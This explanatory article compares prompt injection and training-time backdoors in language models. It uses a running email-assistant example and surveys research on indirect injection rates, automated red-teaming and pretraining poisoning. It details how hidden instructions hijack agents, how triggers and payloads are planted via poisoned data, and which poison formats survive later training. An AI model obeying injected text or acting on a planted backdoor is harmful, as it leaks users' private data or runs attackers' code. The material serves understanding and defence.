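# Prompt injection and training-time backdoors: who can carry out each attack, and how each is detected

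## Two places to attack a language model: its input and its weights

Prompt injection and training-time backdoors are two kinds of attack on large language models. In a prompt injection, the attacker places hostile instructions in the text that a model reads while it runs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the model before its victims use it, so that it behaves normally until a chosen condition, the trigger, activates a hidden behaviour. Both can lead to the same harm, such as an assistant sending private files to a stranger, but they require different kinds of access, and defenders have to look for them in different places.

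Research on backdoors in neural networks goes back to image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a network that recognised street signs accurately but misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Simon Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted the first examples. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) then described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker's instructions arrive in a web page, an email or other content that the user didn't write.

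### How a model turns text into output

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. As *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes it, the model takes the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and adds the most probable one as $x_{n+1}$. It then repeats this with the longer sequence to produce $x_{n+2}$. Many systems instead draw at random from the likely tokens. The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

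Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers or human judgements about which of two answers is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training.

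Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application around it, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. They usually pass the model on as a checkpoint, a saved file of its weights. A model whose checkpoint anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

After training, conversations with a model do not change its weights, so the information it needs for the task at hand has to be in its context, which is all the text it processes before producing its next output. The context usually opens with a system prompt, in which the application's developer explains what the model is for, followed by the user's request and any documents the software has fetched. An agent is a model connected to tools. Surrounding software reads the model's output, carries out any command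 in it, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message, and adds the result to the context for the next round.

All of this reaches the model as one stream of tokens, with no separate channels for instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' weaknesses to this lack of separation.

### The same two places in symbols

Let $x$ stand for the context, $\theta$ for the weights and $y$ for the output. The model is then a probability distribution over outputs,

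$$p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

read as "the probability of output $y$, given context $x$, under weights $\theta$". The output may be a paragraph for the user or a command to a tool.

An attacker who wants a particular output $y$ can change either the input $x$ or the weights $\theta$. Prompt injection replaces $x$ with a context $x'$ that contains the attacker's instructions, and the unaltered model then samples its output from $p_\theta(y \mid x')$. A backdoor replaces $\theta$ with $\theta'$, so the model samples from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$ even though $x$ contains no injected instructions.

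Security research on image classifiers had already distinguished attacks on a model's input from attacks on its weights. Gu and colleagues contrasted their backdoor with adversarial examples, which are images changed imperceptibly to make an honestly trained network misclassify them. They compared adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoored network misbehaves because someone trained it to.

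A backdoor also has to stay out of sight, which makes it more specific than "bad weights". Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it as a conditional policy, a policy being a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In simplified form:

$$
p_{\theta'}(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(y \mid x), & T(x) = 1 \\
p_{\text{benign}}(y \mid x), & T(x) = 0
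\end{cases}
$$

The trigger test $T$ equals 1 when the context satisfies the attacker's condition and 0 otherwise. The condition could be a rare string, but Matsuoka also lists dates, combinations of ordinary subject terms, the presence of a certain tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. The attacker wants the malicious behaviour to appear reliably when $T = 1$, the model to stay as useful as before when $T = 0$, and the backdoor to hardly ever activate by accident. The formula is an idealisation. A real backdoored model can miss its trigger or activate without it, and its weights don't contain a line of code that computes $T$.

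Gu and colleagues used nearly the same function for images, returning 1 if the picture contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. They assumed that the victim tests the delivered network on his own images and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some threshold $a^*$. A backdoored network can pass because his images do not contain the trigger. In the street-sign experiments, accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

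Matsuoka's full formula separates the current conversation from retrieved documents, stored memory and the settings of the surrounding software. This matters because a dormant rule of the form "if $T$, then misbehave" can also be stored in an agent's notes or configuration, where it outlasts a single conversation and leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged. Such a rule, called a contextual implant, behaves much like a backdoor, and an attacker can plant it by prompt injection, so it is always necessary to state where the rule is stored.

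### One assistant, attacked twice

Suppose an office manager has connected an email assistant to her mailbox and her firm's shared files, and it can send messages in her name. Every morning she asks it to summarise her unread mail.

In the injected version, the weights are clean. A stranger sends her a message whose last paragraph tells the assistant to forward the contracts folder to an outside address. When she asks for her summary, the software copies that message into the context alongside her request, and the model follows the stranger's instruction. Li and Fung's *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes almost the same case, except that the attacker is after credit card details in old emails. Greshake and colleagues had already identified assistants that read mail, access personal data and send mail as a likely target.

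In the backdoored version, someone altered the weights before the firm installed the model. One morning a colleague's message, not a stranger's, happens to include the words "the revised Tuesday agenda", and the assistant forwards the contracts folder to the same outside address. The phrase is the trigger, and the forwarding is the payload, the action the attacker wants. The words are ordinary, but the combination has to be uncommon because, as Vassilev and colleagues note in their glossary, a trigger that appeared often in normal use would hurt the model's performance and make its users suspicious. The attacker can wait for someone to use the phrase by chance or send it himself.

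*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a laboratory example of a fine-tuned agent that answers ordinary questions as expected. When a question contains certain terms, the agent collects stored information about the user and sends it out while still giving a helpful reply.

Suppose the firm discovers the leak and pulls the assistant's activity log. In both versions it lists the same steps:

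1. the assistant opened the unread messages;
2. it opened the contracts folder;
3. it sent an email with attachments to an outside address;
4. it gave the user her summary.

Matsuoka points out that transient injections, weight backdoors, contextual implants and ordinary malware can all leave the same trace of tool use but require different forensic evidence. If the log also preserved the full text of the context, an investigator could find the stranger's paragraph in the injection case. In the backdoored case, she would find a routine message about a meeting, containing nothing that reads as an instruction. Deleting the suspicious message is a poor way to tell the two cases apart, because the forwarding would stop in both, though in the backdoored case only until the next message containing the phrase.

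Running the same mail through a second copy of the model, one with weights known to be sound, would tell her more.

| Weights | Ordinary mail | Mail with the stranger's instruction | Mail with the trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Summary | Forwards the files, if the injection works | Summary |
| Backdoored | Summary | May also forward them, since a backdoor gives no protection against injection | Forwards the files |

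The right-hand column separates the two causes, but only if she has a trustworthy copy of the model to compare with and kept the message containing the phrase. A firm that downloaded its only copy from an unknown party may have neither.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) mentions that attackers can also combine a backdoor with prompt injection to extract private data from an agent.

Whether either attack leaks data depends on the system around the model as well as the model itself. For prompt injection, Willison's rule of thumb, which he calls the lethal trifecta, is that a system is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An assistant that reads and sends mail has all three by design. For a backdoor, Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a leak to succeed: a secret within reach, an activated trigger,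 the authority to act, an outgoing route and somebody able to receive the result. By this reasoning, a backdoored model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data anywhere. Matsuoka's list does not include untrusted content, because the trigger can come from a trusted colleague.

### Jailbreaking, plain poisoning and malware

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to produce output that its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. Willison (2024) objected to this usage in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". Li and Fung call prompt injection a technique and jailbreaking an objective, and Van hamme, in *Unmasking Prompt Injection Attacks*, likewise describes prompt injection as one method of jailbreaking. A backdoor is another method, since an attacker can train a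 model to stop refusing requests whenever a secret word appears. Vassilev and colleagues instead define a jailbreak as an attack that the system's primary user carries out through the prompt. The leaking email assistant is not a case of jailbreaking under either definition, because the assistant is allowed to forward mail and the office manager is the victim, who has not tried to get around any restriction.

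Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. Xu and Parhi treat backdoors as a special type of data poisoning with a hidden trigger. That fits many cases, but it leaves out backdoors made without poisoned data, and Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to set the network's parameters directly. Poisoning doesn't always produce a backdoor either. Someone might plant text that leads the email assistant to describe one supplier favourably whenever the name comes up. This fault is in the weights, but anyone who asks about the supplier can see it, so a buyer's tests have a fair chance of exposing it. Gu and colleagues argued similarly that a validation set would have revealed the damage in an earlier experiment, where an attacker who poisoned 10 percent of the training data could get a chosen class misclassified with 99 percent success.

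Targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning sometimes overlap. Vassilev and colleagues say that targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour on particular inputs, while backdoor poisoning makes it respond to a pattern. But their example of targeted poisoning includes queries that contain a "trigger word". A workable test for a backdoor is whether the attacker chose the condition so that the behaviour would stay hidden in ordinary use.

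A model file can also contain malware. Some file formats, including Python's Pickle, can run ordinary program code when a computer loads the file. That code could copy the contracts folder without the model producing any output, even if the weights in the file are sound. Matsuoka considers such malware easier than a backdoor for attackers to implement reliably and for defenders to find with existing software-security tools. A file that passes a malware scan may still hold a backdoored model, because the scan looks for executable code and a backdoor consists of numbers.

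### Terms for judging attacks and detectors

A claim that an attack works, or that a defence stops it, is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues classify capabilities by what the attacker controls: part of the training data, the model's parameters, the queries sent to it, or outside resources such as documents the model will later read. The stranger who writes to the office manager controls one outside resource. Attackers' knowledge of the weights ranges from complete to none. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and adjusts the attack to it.

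The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites work by Pallakonda and colleagues on backdoored agents that sent out credentials on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests. That rate applies only once the altered weights are in the victim's system and the trigger has arrived, and it does not measure how hard it is to meet either condition. For an injection, an attempt usually means putting one hostile text in front of the model. A low success rate can mislead here because the attacker may be able to try again. If each message independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent.

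Evaluating a detector requires two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of real attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A stricter threshold for flagging usually lowers both, so either rate is nearly useless without the other.

How far to trust an alarm depends on a further quantity, the base rate $b$, which is the share of all items that really are attacks. With true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, the probability that a flagged item is a real attack is

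$$\frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one email in 10,000 carries an injection, and that a filter catches 95 percent of injections but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless mail. Out of a million emails, the filter catches 95 of the 100 injections but also flags 9,999 harmless emails, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent raises the share of genuine alarms to just under half.

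The formula also applies to a scanner that searches checkpoints for backdoors. If one checkpoint in a thousand is backdoored and the scanner wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, it raises about fifty false alarms for each backdoored checkpoint it finds, even if it never misses one.

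## How injected text takes control of a running model

The stranger puts instructions in his message to the office manager, and her AI assistant follows them, so he doesn't need to break into her firm's systems.

### From a stranger's email to a forwarded folder

The attacker starts by putting his text where the assistant will read it. For an email assistant, he only has to send a message, but other agents read other things. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which the hostile text sat in customer reviews, in the comments and configuration files of code repositories, and in advertisements on web pages. An outsider can plausibly write to all of these. He doesn't need to choose a victim either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable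 5.1 that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.)

The stranger's message has no effect until the office manager asks for her morning summary and the assistant opens her unread messages, including the stranger's. Opening them is a legitimate part of the task she requested.

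Next, the software adds the messages to the context. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $u$ for her request and $d$ for the retrieved mail. The model receives them joined end to end:

$$x = s \,\Vert\, u \,\Vert\, d.$$

The attacker controls part of $d$, so he can turn $x$ into $x' = s \,\Vert\, u \,\Vert\, d'$ without changing $s$ or $u$. The software uses tokens to mark where each part begins, and the model has learned what those tokens usually mean. But nothing in the model's arithmetic prevents the text in $d'$ from affecting the output as strongly as the text in $s$ or $u$.

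The model then computes its next token from the whole sequence. Its developers have trained it to follow instructions, so a sentence that reads like an instruction tends to make the matching output more likely, wherever it appears in the sequence. To use invented numbers, the probability that the assistant starts a command to forward the contracts folder might be one in a million with ordinary mail, but 2 percent or 60 percent with the stranger's paragraph in $d'$. Once the model has produced the command, the command joins the context, and the model computes the next tokens from a text in which the assistant is already forwarding files.

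Finally, the software runs the command with the office manager's permissions. It can check that the command is well formed and that the assistant is allowed to send mail, but the command doesn't show which sentence in the context prompted it.

A user may not notice that an injection has succeeded. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user got a normal-looking summary with the deadline missing. Most agents log the tools they use, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

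### Why SQL injection is a poor comparison

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, a flaw web developers know. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers find an order by surname and inserts whatever they type straight into the query. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the query and perhaps read everyone's orders.

The cure is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it:

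`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The surname arrives separately and fills the gap. The operation is already set by then, so the database treats anything the customer types as a surname.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that developers who expect a cure like the one for SQL injection will build unsafe systems. A language model has no step where the operation is fixed before the data is added. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". A programmer can write a template such as "Summarise the following message: ?", but the template and the message enter the model as one run of tokens, and the model's output depends on both.

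In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter can't block the CV's contents because they are supposed to affect the score. She wants the model to consider the candidate's experience but ignore his instruction, so it has to tell the two apart by their meaning as it reads.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its greater authority for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully repair a model, so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks and keep models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully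 solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The argument is that the model itself can't guarantee protection against injections. It doesn't establish how often they succeed, because a model with no enforced boundary might still follow injected instructions only rarely. It also doesn't rule out defending against injections with restrictions in the software around the model, as David C recommends.

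### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers try to teach the model to respect the missing boundary. They rank the sources of text in the context, usually with the system prompt first, the user second, and material returned by tools last, with no authority of its own. They then train the model on cases where the sources conflict. For example, the user asks the assistant only to read the inbox, but a message contains an instruction to forward all of it, and training favours the response that ignores that instruction. Training adjusts the weights to lower $p_\theta(y_{\text{mal}} \mid x')$, the probability of the attacker's desired output $y_{\text{mal}}$, across many different injected contexts $x'$.

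OpenAI produces many of its training attacks with GPT-Red, a model built to attack its other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red trains together with a defending model. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes the defender fail, and the defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes its original task. If the defender didn't have to finish the task, it could score perfectly by refusing to read any mail.

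The training makes attacks much less likely to succeed. GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time, but it works less than 10 percent of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no rise in refusals of legitimate requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent.

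Those percentages come from attacks by GPT-Red, which had also helped train the model. On a set of attacks collected by Gray Swan, an AI security company, at least one attack succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts 8.5 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3 percent of the time. The two tests also differ in other ways, but we would expect this gap if the training protects best against attacks that resemble its examples.

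No simple rule separates good instructions from bad ones. If the office manager tells her assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks, an instruction in that email carries her authority, but the same instruction from a stranger does not. A model trained to ignore every instruction in a document would fail at this task, so a model has to judge each case from the surrounding text, part of which the attacker wrote. The harmful action may also look routine. Dziemian and colleagues chose actions close to the agent's existing work, such as marking an email as read.

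The attacker can also keep rewording, while training covers a finite number of examples. More examples need not help if they are all alike. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a big collection may contain the same attack many times over. (A red team attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

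In the competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44 and 81 percent also worked on each of the other models. Dziemian and colleagues infer a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science exam and attack success was −0.31, which is not statistically significant in so small a group.

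### What decides the damage

A hijacked model can only use the tools it has. David C tells designers to assume that an attacker who gets an injection through has direct access to all of them.

In data theft, each part of Willison's lethal trifecta has a separate role. Untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction in, private data is what he takes, and the outgoing channel delivers it to him. If the office manager's assistant could read only colleagues' messages, the stranger would have to get into a colleague's account or persuade a colleague to forward his text. If it could read her mail but not the shared files, the contracts folder would be safe, but he could still ask for her private mail. If it could read everything but send nothing, the files would stay inside the firm. Sending includes opening web pages as well as emailing, because requests to outside servers can carry data.

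An assistant that cannot send data out of the system can still do harm. The user who missed the contract deadline lost no data. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. According to Help Net Security, GPT-Red cut the price of one item to the permitted minimum of $0.50, got an expensive new item listed at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. These attacks required untrusted input and the ability to act, but did not require confidential data to leave the system.

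Even a model without tools can cause damage if someone relies on its answer. If the recruiter's model only prints a score, the hidden line in the CV can still get the wrong person an interview.

### How often injections succeed

The table gives results for models without the detectors that vendors add specifically against injection, except that OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. "Computer use" means the agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The share of attempts that worked is easily confused with the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, but it is usually much lower.

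| Test | Setting | Attempts allowed | Did the attacker adapt? | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, models of 2025 (Dziemian and colleagues) | Tool use, coding, computer use | About 272,000 in all | Yes, people revised their texts after seeing replies | 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 (Anthropic) | Tool use, coding, computer use | 15 per scenario | No, fixed set of 1,804 attacks | Within 15 attempts: Fable 5.1 1.0%, Opus 5 4.8%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% |
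| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 (OpenAI) | Tool use, coding, computer use | 15 per scenario | No, fixed set of 1,810 attacks | Within 15 attempts: GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% |
| Shade, an automated attacker (Anthropic) | Coding | 200 per scenario | Trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | Opus 5: 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1: 9.26%, 31 of 40 |
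| Stronger version of Shade (Anthropic) | Coding | 200 per scenario | Trained on the same scenarios, for longer and on more varied attacks | Opus 5: 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1: 56.87%, 38 of 40 |
| Shade (Anthropic) | Computer use | 200 per scenario | Yes, optimised on the test scenarios | Opus 5: 0.18% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios. Fable 5.1: 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Attacks by professional red-teamers (Anthropic) | Browser | 10 per scenario | Not to these models, since the testers developed the attacks on Opus 4.7 | Opus 5: 2.09% of attempts, 7 of 110 scenarios. Fable 5.1: 2.64%, 10 of 110 |

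The competition gave attackers more help than they would normally have. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. However, the organisers generally counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16 percent of attempts, but concealed it in only about half of those. Across all models, attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82 percent), followed by computer use (3.13 percent) and coding (2.51 percent).

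Repeated attempts raise the chance of a successful injection, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on computer-use tasks. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6 percent. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would have been almost 100 percent. Presumably, attacks succeeded early on some tasks and never on others. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

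Better training can make an attacker succeed far more often. Against Opus 5 in coding, Shade's success rate rose from 2.68 percent of attempts to 90.93 percent on the same 40 scenarios when Gray Swan trained it longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reasonably calls the stronger test highly permissive, since a real attacker seldom gets to practise on the target system and risks discovery with each attempt. Still, the first test did not measure what a well-prepared attacker could do.

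Opus 4.8, an older model, answered some of the requests in Fable 5.1's coding tests, because Anthropic's system sends it any request that triggers a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests. All of the stronger Shade's successful attacks in these tests came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Users are still at risk, since their assistant is as vulnerable as whichever model answers the request.

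Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, the lowest rate of any model tested, and 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the rates were 4.8 and 27.0 percent. The increase for Opus 5 can't be attributed to the new attacks alone, because the September test also let an older model answer some requests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a newer benchmark built around long business tasks. PromptArmor, which sells security services, claims that it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

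Browser tests have produced the most encouraging results. In July, attacks on Opus 5 alone succeeded in 3.70 percent of attempts, and with Anthropic's detectors and action filter switched on, none succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's headline about a possible solution refers to this result. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, even if future attacks resemble those in the test. Adaptive attackers are harder to stop. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent of the time with improved safeguards.

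An attacker can search privately for a text that works and send out only that one, so these percentages don't measure the share of users he would reach. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt is therefore a better guide to how long the search takes than to how many of a thousand inboxes the finished email would compromise.

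## How a backdoor gets into a model's weights

The attacker could have created the backdoor that made the office manager's assistant respond to the words "the revised Tuesday agenda" by planting text in the model's pretraining data, planting examples in a smaller fine-tuning set, or editing the weights of a finished checkpoint. If he planted data, the backdoor entered the weights when the developer trained the model on it.

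### How examples teach a conditional rule

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer fine-tunes an email assistant on 10,000 exchanges in which the correct output is a summary. An attacker slips in 100 more, in which the mail contains the phrase and the supposedly correct output is a command to forward a folder. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, describe such training as a single minimisation over a clean set and a poisoned set. Written as two sums, it is

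$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} L(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}} L(f_\theta(x), y) \right].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and the loss $L$ measures how far that output is from the example's output $y$. Training adjusts the weights to make the total as small as possible. All 10,100 examples are in the same file, with no label that the developer's software could use to separate the two sums.

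At first the model summarises everything, so the first sum is small and the second is large. Learning to forward files in response to all mail would shrink the second sum but raise the first. Learning to forward them only when the phrase is present also shrinks the second sum but barely raises the first, since hardly any clean examples contain the phrase. Each update moves the weights towards a lower total, so training tends to end at the conditional rule. The clean examples help the attacker by preserving the model's ordinary behaviour.

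By the same reasoning, clean examples that happen to meet the trigger condition should weaken the backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested this with models that sort news articles by topic but give one fixed label to articles of a certain length. With 20 correctly labelled articles of exactly that length in the training data, the attack still succeeded 96.88 percent of the time. With 100, the rate fell to 78.12 percent. When the trigger was any length above a threshold, the attack succeeded 94.90 percent of the time even with 100 correctly labelled articles that met the condition.

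The learned condition is also imprecise. In another experiment, the model was supposed to reveal its system prompt when the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15 percent of the time at 60 tokens, 55 percent at 63 and 100 percent at 67. The rate rose gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1, as the trigger test $T(x)$ does in the idealised formula.

Wen and colleagues observed part of the change inside the network. The early layers of any language model carry information about the input's length. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal state to tell long inputs from short ones. In a clean news-sorting model, the classifier's score fell to 0.90 by layer 34, on a scale where 1.0 means it always ranks a long input above a short one. Length has little to do with an article's topic, so sorting by topic did not require preserving it. In the backdoored model, the score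 stayed at 1.0 through the final layer.

### Poisoned pretraining data

Anyone can publish web pages that may end up in pretraining data, but researchers assumed in earlier experiments that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to write 260 million tokens, and larger models trained on more data would require even more.

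In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

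Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on these documents could learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. Such a backdoor could make an assistant useless whenever it opens a page containing the trigger. The researchers chose this payload partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, before the model was trained to be an assistant.

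They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means the tokens are on average as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger at the end, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, no model acquired a reliable backdoor.

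The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The same number of documents was enough to backdoor both models, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

The loss argument may explain this, because extra web pages without the trigger create little pressure during training to change what the model does after it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur. In a second set of experiments, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. However, continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

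The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to every model or every backdoor. The largest frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Gibberish is also an unusually easy payload, because the model doesn't have to produce any particular token, let alone a working command. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

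Anthropic writes in its own account of the study that the number of documents was not the attacker's main obstacle, because getting any chosen page into a developer's training data is harder. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. The result shows how much poisoned text is needed to create a backdoor, but not how easily an outsider can get that text into the training data.

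### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous payload and extended the experiment to a working agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer's command line, in three stages: training on example answers and terminal sessions, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check automatically.

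The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is fixed, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so he doesn't have to decide during pretraining what he will do to the victim.

One trigger was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at that company. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the command.

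| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages look higher than they would for single attempts because Hu and colleagues ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If the runs were independent, a success rate of about 8 percent per run would produce the 92.7 percent figure. The true average per run may be well above 8 percent, since some prompts are probably more susceptible than others. The 32-run measure suits an attacker who expects many users to meet the trigger and needs only one success.

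The backdoor was almost invisible before agent training because the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format agents use to issue commands. Once clean examples had taught it that format, the malicious command appeared too. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the command appeared at a rate of 92.0 percent after the first stage, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third.

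Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06 percent of runs when the trigger was removed from the rare-string tests. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned model. Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, with or without the trigger, so the planted documents caused the behaviour.

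The form of those documents mattered greatly. Some were mock conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the connection in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about some software. With the file-path trigger, the prose produced the 92.7 percent in the table, while the mock conversations reached 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but not a belief, because nothing in the clean data contradicts the belief. Either way, a filter that searches web text for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective documents.

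The attack used far more poisoned documents than the 250 in the 2025 study. A share of 0.1 percent is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. In a separate run with the rare string, Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, which together hold about as many tokens as the 250 longer ones. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure comes from one run, and the results are noisy. In a run with twenty times as many documents, the rate was only 0.8 percent.

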